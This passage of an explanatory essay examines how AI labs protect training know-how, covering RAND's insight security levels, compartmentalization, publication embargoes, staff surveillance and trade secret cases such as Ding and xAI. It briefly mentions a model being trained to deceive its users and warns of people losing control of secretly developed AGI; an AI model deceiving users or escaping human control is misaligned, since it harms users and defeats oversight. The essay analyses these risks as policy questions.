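Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, argues against secret development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the project's essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. If a company develops it in secret, he argues, perhaps a few dozen people will be responsible for checking whether it is safe. He expects a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which warnings to take seriously. He warns that people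 could lose control of the system if this group misjudges it, and that even if the group judges correctly, it will have power that nobody outside can hold to account.

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race between developers worse. He changed his mind because he came to believe that developers were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China would probably find out what American labs were doing anyway. He cites the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

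His proposals call for less disclosure than the title might suggest. He wants companies to publish what their best internal models can do, explain why they believe those models are safe, and let at least 10,000 outside researchers test them under supervision. He does not ask companies to publish their weights or training recipes. A lab could do everything he proposes and still keep its method for ordering training data secret.

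That resolves some of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner, who mostly worries about a rival learning how to build the systems. AI Frontiers takes a similar middle position and calls for both stronger protection against theft and more disclosure to the government about internal models. But the two aims sometimes conflict. Outside researchers who want to know why a model deceives its users may need to know how the lab rewarded it during training, which could be one of the lab's most valuable secrets. Every outsider who learns that secret could also leak it.

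There are other arguments for letting methods spread. More companies can build competitive products, which lowers prices and makes customers less dependent on a few suppliers. Pilz and colleagues expect small groups and individuals to try a wider range of uses than large companies do. Universities can study the systems people use. Defenders also benefit. For example, a hospital's security team can use a cheap, capable model to look for weaknesses in the hospital's network.

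The strength of this last argument depends on the field. It is fairly convincing for software, where defenders with the staff and money can fix the flaws they find. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on it in general, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than for defence.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how to protect an insight once somebody has decided to, but take no position on which insights labs should protect and which they should share. They note that the right decision may change as new abilities emerge. People on both sides can therefore use their framework, but it leaves the decision with the labs, which have a commercial reason to keep useful methods secret whether or not the methods are dangerous.

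### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Two labs recently decided to withhold dangerous knowledge. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

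These weaknesses concern the mathematics of encryption. They are not algorithmic insights of the kind AI labs protect, and knowing them would not help anybody train a better model. But the companies faced the same choice about whether to publish a method that others could misuse.

Anthropic had been open about two other, lower-risk attacks, which it described in July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use.

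Withholding details of the December findings led to public speculation. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or revealed how badly the weaknesses damaged them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), the speculation grew increasingly dire, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were only days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. The companies replied that the findings were no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders have little means of checking that claim.

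Secrecy may not last long here either. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, so a third could do the same. The statement notes that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The companies can make their secret less dangerous. They and the government are urging everyone to move to newer encryption standards that the weaknesses do not affect, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Once most organisations have switched, the withheld attacks will be much less useful. There is no similar fix for a cheaper way to train a dangerous model, which stays useful until something better replaces it. A lab that withholds such a method may therefore have to protect it for years.

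## What would it take to protect know-how, and what would it cost?

A lab can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers. It can't do that with a training method, but it can organise the work so that few people understand more than one part of it. This compartmentalization is the main principle behind the five insight security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose.

Keeping a file on a server leaves fewer places for a thief to find it, and dividing know-how into compartments limits how much a thief can get from any one place or person. A lab might separate its model designs from its methods for processing training data, or its current methods from its plans for future research. RAND also suggests separating general improvements from methods specific to dangerous capabilities, so a lab could guard a hazardous biology technique closely even if it had little commercial value.

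The number of compartments matters a great deal. Suppose a lab divides its secrets equally among *m* compartments, each employee knows the contents of one, and *s* spies work in compartments chosen at random. On average, the share of the secrets that the spies learn between them is

1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*s*.

The next table assumes five spies, the number that Dean's starting rate of 0.5% gives for a thousand employees.

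| Compartments | Share of secrets exposed | Pairs of compartments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 67% | 10 |
| 10 | 41% | 45 |
| 50 | 10% | 1,225 |

The last column counts the pairs of compartments whose members might need something from each other. This is a crude measure of inconvenience, since most pairs would seldom have anything to discuss, but the count grows much faster than the protection does. Real losses would probably be worse than these averages, because a foreign intelligence service would try to place its spies near the most valuable secrets.

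### From basic precautions to a guarded site

Each insight level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions | Daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | Intrusion monitoring, nondisclosure agreements that cover insights | Almost unchanged |
| ISL2 | One capable professional | Need-to-know sharing, centrally managed devices, exit procedures | Staff ask before they see another team's sensitive work |
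| ISL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Formal compartments, labelled files, monitoring of behaviour | No personal laptops or USB drives, clear desks, formal requests |
| ISL4 | Leading state-sponsored group | Separate encryption keys, isolated networks, shielded rooms | Phones stay outside, guards may search bags, foreign travel needs approval |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | Separate secure buildings, security clearances, separate suppliers | All sensitive work happens on site, and some staff may have to live there |

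At ISL1 the lab also keeps its experimental models off the public internet and blocks macros, the small programs inside office documents that can carry malware. At ISL2 the lab closes gaps that a capable opportunist would look for. For example, it encrypts every device that holds an insight and trains researchers to expect that someone may try to steal their work.

ISL3 is designed for the possibility that the thief already works for the lab. Software learns each employee's normal behaviour and raises an alert if someone suddenly starts opening another project's files. Labels on sensitive files prevent staff from copying them to an unapproved folder or cloud service. Security staff randomly check desks and devices, and occasionally take a machine apart to look for hidden hardware.

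At ISL4, the lab stops trusting ordinary software and hardware at critical points. The operating system tracks sensitive information from file to file and marks every copy or extract. Nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. People in powerful positions must take holidays, so that whoever covers for them might notice anything odd. Staff must disclose relationships that somebody could use to pressure them.

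ISL5 requires the most valuable insights to be kept in buildings that meet the American government's standard for handling secret intelligence. It also limits work on certain insights to people who hold one particular country's security clearance or have passed an equivalent check. A company with research teams in several countries would have to exclude some of its experts from those projects.

### Dr. Chen's request

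RAND follows Dr. Chen, the data researcher who asks about a secret training recipe, through all five levels. Her team needs the answer to decide which data to prioritise next.

At ISL1, she can read the full recipe, and an intruder who takes over her account gets it too, along with every other team's methods.

At ISL2, only people who need the repository can open it. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the mix of data. An intruder in her account gets that summary and the data team's own files, but not the recipe. This improves security a lot with very little technology. But it depends on people judging every request well, and a busy head might find it quicker to send the whole document. An intruder could also write to the head in Dr. Chen's name and ask for more.

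ISL3 turns the habit into a procedure. The recipe now belongs to a compartment called ALPINE, and Dr. Chen works in another called SUMMIT. The names reveal nothing about what the compartments contain. Somebody in ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. The system raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An intruder in Dr. Chen's account would get only the summary and SUMMIT's own material, and would risk discovery by asking several compartments for more.

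At ISL4, two people in ALPINE must approve the request. Dr. Chen's copy carries a unique marker, and her computer applies the same export restrictions to anything she writes from it. Each compartment also has its own encryption keys, so an attacker with full control of every SUMMIT server could not read the recipe itself. The attacker could still learn something from Dr. Chen's summary, which is on one of those servers, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues slightly overstate the protection when they say the attacker would learn nothing about ALPINE.

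At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She applies through administrators whose clearance does not cover the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a removable drive to a handover point. Someone who takes over her account still gets SUMMIT's material and the summary. A foreign intelligence service would have to recruit someone in ALPINE or break into its building to get the recipe.

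At ISL2 and above, Dr. Chen receives much the same summary, and so does anyone who controls only her account. Levels above ISL2 mainly protect against attackers who do more, such as taking over a whole department's machines or recruiting an employee. A lab worried mainly about stolen passwords could therefore get much of the benefit from ISL2.

The example also assumes that somebody can write a summary that helps Dr. Chen without giving the method away. This is harder with a short insight. For the invented method of saving hard training text for the end of a run, a useful summary might have to include instructions for the data team to collect more proofs and technical papers and grade them by difficulty. A competent rival who read that could guess that the order of the text mattered, though not that the weight adjustments had to shrink at the same point. If the summary left out the grading,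 the data team might collect the wrong material. Dr. Chen would also have to make another request for any follow-up question, even one a colleague could have answered in a minute.

### Is the protection worth the disruption?

The experts in RAND's study mostly agreed that the lower levels, ISL1 and ISL2, are basic good practice, and RAND thinks many developers may already have these measures. The experts saw people as the main risk, so they also agreed that personnel checks, monitoring and exit procedures were critical investments.

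The higher security levels were more controversial. Experts disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets justified the disruption, though they generally did not dispute that strong security was needed or that it would be expensive. They were also split over physical measures such as soundproof rooms and electronic shielding.

Even ISL2 may disrupt research more than the experts' agreement suggests. Need-to-know sharing affects research, whereas encrypting laptops hardly does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves call such sharing "a meaningful departure from the open knowledge-sharing culture" at many organisations. A researcher may not know that another team has already solved a problem, and so never ask for the answer.

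RAND describes the costs in words, without estimating dollars or lost months, so the figures here are a rough calculation. If security slows a lab's research by a tenth, the lab loses about 1.2 months of progress a year, and if the slowdown is a quarter, it loses three months. At threefold yearly progress, a leak of the hard-text method gives a rival a little over two months of progress. A lab that slowed itself by a quarter would therefore have to prevent more than one such leak a year to keep the same lead over that rival. A leak of a method that halves the compute would give the rival nearly eight months, so preventing one would easily justify the slowdown.

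This calculation covers only the lead over one competitor. It leaves out harm to the public, which could justify a much larger slowdown to protect a few hazardous insights. It also assumes that the measures work, but a lab might accept the slowdown and still lose the secret because someone remembers it and passes it on.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think ordinary companies can reach ISL3, since defence contractors already maintain similar controls. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a lab operates, and some measures may be impossible without government help. Secure buildings and enough cleared staff can take years to arrange. A lab that waits for proof that a foreign state is trying to steal its secrets may start too late, so RAND recommends planning early, even if a lab may never need the highest levels.

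### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build the atomic bomb tried both strict compartmentalization and open discussion. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Leslie Groves, the general in charge, describes compartmentalization as the very heart of security. He wanted each person to know only what their job required. Most of the more than 100,000 people who worked on the project did not know they were helping to build a bomb until the United States dropped it.

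Robert Oppenheimer wanted the scientists designing the weapon at Los Alamos to share their work because their problems were closely connected. The physicists' calculations depended on what the explosives specialists could achieve and on how the metals behaved. He held a weekly colloquium where scientific staff could discuss the work of the whole laboratory, which Groves disliked but tolerated. The army instead isolated the laboratory from the outside world with guards, travel restrictions and mail censors. In RAND's terms, Los Alamos had some of ISL5's protections against outsiders, but its scientists could talk to each other almost as freely as at ISL1.

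In a talk published as *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how compartmentalization could slow work on the atomic bomb. A group of technically trained soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they began working nights, invented better procedures, and finished nine problems in three months. Feynman had also just taken over the group, and the soldiers had learned to run several problems at once, so lifting the secrecy explains only part of the ninefold increase in their rate.

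The other example concerned safety. Workers at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, were purifying uranium for the bomb. Officers there had some idea how much uranium a bomb needed, but did not know that water slows neutrons and makes a much smaller quantity dangerous. The people who understood this worked in a different compartment from those exposed to the danger. The plant was handling uranium in solution, and a visiting physicist from Los Alamos realised that its procedures could lead to an accidental chain reaction.

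Openness also carried risks. Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, which is roughly in line with the spy rate Dean assumes. It is hard to say whether stricter compartments would have helped much. Klaus Fuchs worked on the theory of how to compress the plutonium bomb's core, so he learned much of what he passed on through his own job. Stricter compartments might have done more to limit what David Greenglass could pass on, since he was an army machinist whose work did not require knowledge of the full design.

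This history supports the experts' warnings about lost productivity and suggests that perimeter security alone does not stop spies. But the comparison with AI labs is limited, because Los Alamos was working against a wartime deadline and its scientists could not easily leave for a competitor that offered better pay and fewer rules.

### Tents at OpenAI

OpenAI's "tenting" is the best-documented use of compartments at an AI lab. Employees can discuss a sensitive project only with others who have permission to know about it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the company used tenting for code, data and conversations about o1. It also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, isolated some systems from outside networks and blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval.

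SiliconANGLE was summarising a Financial Times report, in which unnamed people close to OpenAI said the company had sped up the changes after DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on the same report, includes OpenAI's explanation that the changes were part of a general investment in security and not a response to any one incident. Either way, tents would do little to prevent distillation through the public product, which OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of.

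Tenting slowed OpenAI's work and made it harder for teams to collaborate. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that more people were gradually getting access to just what they needed. The early version was less flexible than RAND's example, in which Dr. Chen can get a summary without joining the training team's compartment. All-or-nothing access may also be less secure than it looks, because a manager who needs a colleague's help has to let that colleague into the whole project.

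OpenAI's tents resemble the compartments of ISL3 on RAND's scale, while its fingerprint scans and isolated networks belong to ISL4. An attacker will look for whatever is missing, so a lab can have several ISL4 measures and still be well below ISL4 overall.

Outsiders have estimated where the leading labs fall on the scale. In April 2025, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for protecting weights, mainly because of the risk from insiders, and thought Google might be at level 3. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the leading companies at about level 3 and credited Anthropic with a level 4 control, which lets only approved programs run. Both estimates mostly concern models, and a company could be at level 3 for its weights while its research documents are open to most of its staff.

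The commentary's own examples give some reason to doubt its rating. In April 2026, an unauthorised group of users used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the same day that Anthropic began a limited release. They did not reach the methods behind the model, but the case shows how access controls can fail at a supplier even when a company has carefully chosen who gets access.

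### Holding back papers at DeepMind

Labs also protect know-how by publishing less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

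According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made Google's Gemini models look bad. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and to contributing to the wider research community.

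An embargo is much less restrictive than permanent secrecy. If a rival waits for the paper and then needs three months to train a model with the new method, a six-month embargo puts DeepMind about nine months ahead. Other researchers still get the method eventually, and the people who discovered it get public credit. The delay helps little if competitors find the method themselves or hire one of its inventors. An embargo on a paper that exposes a weakness in Gemini protects Google's reputation more than its know-how, while customers and safety researchers wait for information they could use.

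The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI startup, warned that the restrictions would stifle innovation, The Next Web reported. The restrictions may also have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed to the losses because the two coincided.

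If so, the rules may have partly defeated their own purpose. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Researchers who change employers take years of experience with them, which can give the new employer more than a company-reviewed paper on one method would.

However, the current and former employees Nolan interviewed gave several other reasons for leaving, including large pay offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public. One former engineer said people who had joined a research lab were suddenly asked to build products. Secrecy alone does not seem to drive researchers away. OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left in 2025 despite its tents, and Anthropic hired 22. Limits on publication probably matter most at a lab that attracted its staff by promising them academic freedom.

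### If AI does the research

Automation might make it easier to keep research in compartments. If AI systems did most of the research, a lab could keep working with far fewer people who understood its methods. In Dean's forecast, this lets the leading American lab reduce the number of people with privileged access to about 100 by the end of 2027. The lab dismisses some staff and separates the rest more strictly.

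The forecast was that staff numbers would grow until the end of 2026, and so far they have. According to Zeki's figures, OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%. These figures don't show how many of the new employees can see the most valuable secrets, so access could be narrowing even as the companies grow. But there is no sign yet of the sharp cut in staff that Dean expects.

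An AI system that does research also needs the methods, and like a coding assistant with broad access, it could carry the recipe from ALPINE to SUMMIT. To prevent this, the lab would have to run separate agents with separate memories. It would then lose some of the benefit of an agent that can connect ideas from across the company, much as it does when it separates its researchers.

Agents are still easier to confine than people. They don't socialize outside work or leave for a competitor, and a lab can keep them on its own servers and record everything they do. Know-how that exists only in their files would be more like weights, which a lab can guard in a few places. But if the lab trained one model on all its research, a thief who took that model's weights might get the contents of every compartment.

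Informing fewer people also leaves fewer who can notice a mistake. Oak Ridge's safety problem was discovered because somebody from another part of the project visited the plant. A hundred researchers supervising thousands of agents, each cleared for one compartment, might miss a danger that depends on how two methods interact.

### Watching the staff

The highest levels require close surveillance of the people who remain. At ISL4, RAND's programme combines data on building entry, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings and message content, and security staff investigate anyone whose behaviour changes significantly. Dean expects the leading American lab to reach the highest level by relocating researchers, isolating its networks and relying mostly on "superhuman AI surveillance and security decision making".

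There is little direct evidence of how such monitoring would affect AI researchers. The Information reported that Meta had limited an employee tracking tool after a staff backlash, which suggests that people in the industry will resist some kinds of monitoring. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies survey their employees before tightening security, and offer support such as counselling, ethics advisers and flexible working arrangements. Flexible working would be hard to combine with ISL4, which allows remote access only from a few approved locations, and impossible for insight work at ISL5, which allows no remote access.

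Surveillance could also deter whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer believes that a secret training method is teaching a model to deceive its users. To explain the problem to a regulator, the engineer may have to describe the method. Monitoring software would record the engineer opening sensitive files, contacting an outsider and arranging an unusual meeting, just as it would if the engineer were selling the method to a rival. Even an engineer with every right to make the report might decide not to risk an investigation.

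RAND includes whistleblower protection from ISL2 upwards, which means a lab must give staff a way to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. That wording does not clearly cover a researcher worried about the safety of the model itself. ISL4 and ISL5 add message monitoring, publication reviews and travel restrictions, but no further protection for people who report a problem.

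A lab could set up a confidential channel to reviewers with clearance for every compartment, and bar its security team from treating contact with them as a sign of disloyalty. Those reviewers would be attractive targets for spies, since they could learn more of the lab's secrets than almost anyone else. They would also need to be independent of the managers who chose the method, or the engineer would have little reason to trust them.

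## What do the law and the labs' own commitments protect?

A lab cannot take back a method it has lost, but it can sue, usually under trade secret law in the United States, where prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for the same conduct. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are turning to these suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other intellectual property protections for AI.

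### What counts as a trade secret

The federal definition of a trade secret, in 18 U.S.C. 1839(3), covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including methods, processes and code, "whether tangible or intangible". The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.

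The invented method of saving hard training text for the end of a run would probably qualify as a trade secret, since it cuts compute by a fifth and nobody outside the lab knows it. In *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a litigator's guide, Tishler (2026) considers that frontier weights and proprietary training methods comfortably meet the definition. Failed experiments can qualify too. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gives the example of expensive research proving that a process will not work.

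The law protects a secret only against people who obtain or use it wrongfully. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. A rival that ran the same thirty experiments and found the same two settings could use them freely. A rival that read OpenAI's announcement of o1 and worked out for itself how to train a reasoning model could also use its method freely.

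A lab that sues also has to identify its secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis from an American law firm, notes that a growing number of courts expect complaints to do this with "sufficient particularity". A company can't just claim whatever its algorithm does. The lab in the example could specify that it puts proofs and technical papers in the last tenth of the run and halves the weight adjustments at the same point. A claim to "our know-how about ordering data" would probably fail, because researchers have published on that subject for years.

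Courts also let employees keep their general knowledge, skill and experience. An engineer who has learned to recognise an unstable training run can use that ability in their next job, even though the previous employer paid for the failed runs they learned from. In England, the Court of Appeal drew a similar line in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), between trade secrets and confidential information that an employee remembers and that becomes part of their own skill. Employees can probably take much of a lab's tacit knowledge with them, although it may be what a competitor most wants from hiring them.

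### A copied file and a memory

Suppose an engineer uploads the forty lines of code and the configuration file to a personal account, then joins a rival. The lab's logs show which files left, when, and from whose laptop. The files also help the lab identify the secret. A court can order the engineer to hand over devices and delete the copies.

If the engineer takes no files but remembers both settings, the same law applies, because a person can misuse a secret without writing it down. But no log records what the engineer remembers, and the lab would have to show that the engineer disclosed or used those particular settings and that the rival's researchers did not find them through their own experiments. If the engineer only suggests trying hard text later in the run, the rival can reasonably say that the idea was already in the literature.

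Some American states allow an employer to argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a sufficiently similar job. California, where many of the leading labs are based, rejects this doctrine. Beck Reed Riden trace the position to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), in which a California court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete agreement. Under federal law, any conditions a judge places on a new job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows".

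California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since the nineteenth century, so an engineer can usually leave one lab and immediately join a direct competitor. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this freedom helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because knowledge spread between firms as people moved. On that view, California labs lose some secrets when employees leave for other labs nearby, but also gain knowledge when they hire from those labs.

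British courts will enforce a non-compete agreement if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using such agreements in Britain to keep some staff from joining competitors for up to a year, while still paying them. A year is long compared with the time many insights stay secret. In the earlier worked example, a lab had sole use of its method for an average of eight months. A year-long restriction could therefore last until such a method was no longer secret, and the lab would not have to prove what the researcher remembered.

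The wait is expensive for the employer and may hurt the researcher's career. Besides protecting secrets, it stops the researcher from using general skills that they are entitled to use. In November 2025 the British government began consulting on whether to restrict or ban these clauses.

### Why a patent is a poor substitute

A patent can stop a rival from using an invention even if the rival discovered it independently, which trade secret law can't do. In exchange, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. Anyone in the world can then read it, but an American patent applies only in the United States.

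Patenting a training method would give away the secret and provide little in return. If the method is useful for only a year, it may be obsolete before the patent office publishes the application. If it is still useful, a competitor can apply it inside a private data centre, where the patent holder has almost no chance of noticing. American courts are also reluctant to uphold patents on abstract mathematical ideas, so a short rule for setting up a training run might not qualify. Patents are more useful for things that outsiders can inspect, such as chips.

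### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied internal documents about the company's AI supercomputers. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he pasted the text into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

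The files described Google's custom chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one machine, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Most of this material concerns computing infrastructure rather than how to train a better model. The software is closer to an algorithmic insight in RAND's sense, because better coordination between chips makes training more efficient.

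Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, telling potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secret.

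His lawyers had argued that Google did not take reasonable measures. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue. Some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. The jury still convicted him. The verdict suggests that a company can share information widely among its staff and still have a trade secret, though other juries may be stricter. It also shows that the legal standard can be well below good security, since RAND's five insight levels call for need-to-know access from the second level up.

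The defence also said that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. This argument failed because the theft charge concerns taking a secret with the intention of benefiting someone other than its owner. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had used Google's designs in a Chinese supercomputer. They had evidence of the uploads and could show that his copying coincided with his efforts to start a company.

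The espionage counts also required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria had thrown out all seven for lack of such proof. Detailed logs of when each file moved were not enough to prove his intent. Timing was a particular problem because prosecutors had charged him over copying that ended in April 2023, but much of their evidence about Chinese state bodies came from that September and October. At a hearing, Chhabria had said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did months later.

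On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000.

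The restitution is tiny compared with what such secrets may be worth. A secret's value to a thief can be very different from the loss its owner can prove. Prosecutors said the documents would have let Ding skip much of a design process that took Google more than ten years. But Google still had the technology, and the defence argued that the company had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

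Ding is appealing, and in October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counted five Chinese entities tied to him. Sanctions let the government act against companies abroad without proving a case to a jury.

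### xAI against Li and OpenAI

The dispute between xAI and OpenAI involves material closer to the know-how that AI labs most want to protect. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. It also said he had admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li denies wrongdoing.

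xAI quickly got a temporary restraining order. It barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew the job offer. A specific allegation about copied files therefore achieved what a non-compete agreement could not have done in California.

The suit against OpenAI, filed that September, went much worse for xAI. Eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI alleged that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied confidential material, and that both had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter on the encrypted app Signal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had alleged misconduct by the employees but not by OpenAI. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the secrets, put them into its systems or made the jobs conditional on getting them.

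The restraining order had made this harder for xAI. Since Li never started work at OpenAI, xAI couldn't argue that he had used its secrets there. Beck Reed Riden points out that a company may weaken a later claim against a competitor by acting quickly against an employee, but waiting could have left xAI's code exposed.

xAI asked for six months to gather more facts. Lin refused and said that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI's amended complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. As Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, recounts, xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted what Li knew about them.

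On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend. She considered it routine to ask candidates about their previous work. She wrote that a different ruling could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

Lin's concern seems reasonable, since otherwise any company that lost an engineer could threaten the next employer with a lawsuit. But a careful competitor could exploit the ruling. Its interviewer could ask an open question about how a candidate improved a model, and the candidate might reveal confidential details. If the interviewer did not ask for anything confidential, the candidate's former employer may have no good claim against the competitor, even if the competitor's researchers learn something useful.

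### Proving use inside a model

If xAI's case had continued, the company would have had to show that OpenAI used its methods. In ordinary software cases, outsiders can sometimes see signs of copying. For example, the design software company Autodesk persuaded a court to let its case against a competitor proceed by pointing to identical quirks and bugs in the two companies' products.

The speed of a competitor's progress can also be evidence that it used stolen code. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of using its code to found a competitor, AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after one of them left, and WeRide's expert considered it impossible to develop these independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on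 the roof, where WeRide's code needed it to be. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues.

The same argument is harder to make about language models. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1. If well-funded labs can move that fast after a public announcement, speed alone is weak evidence of theft. A training method also leaves no evidence as visible as a radar on a roof.

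The best evidence is therefore in the suspected company's records, including its experiment logs, code history and internal messages. A plaintiff can usually demand these only after a judge lets the case proceed, but it needs enough facts beforehand to get the judge's approval. Criminal investigators face less of an obstacle because they can obtain search warrants, but they too need a reason to suspect a particular person or company.

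### Apple and OpenAI

The latest large dispute concerns consumer hardware but also involves people changing jobs. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, accusing them of taking trade secrets to help OpenAI develop devices. OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November, accusing Apple of learning about OpenAI's future products by rehiring someone who had spent six months there. Each company denies the other's allegations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

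OpenAI says 400 people have moved to it from Apple. Such numbers help explain why companies worry, but as xAI found, they don't prove theft. OpenAI instead relies on specific documents that it says the rehired employee took, and infers from the timing that he may have joined to steal them.

OpenAI and its co-defendants say that Apple's case depends on evidence from unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he had left. OpenAI also accuses Apple of encouraging staff to work on personal devices and accounts, then making it hard for them to separate their own information from the company's. No court has ruled on either company's account. But if personal and work files share an account, an investigator may have trouble telling deliberate theft from an automatic backup.

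### Can distillation be misappropriation?

No published court decision settles whether distilling a rival's model can be misappropriation of a trade secret, according to Tishler.

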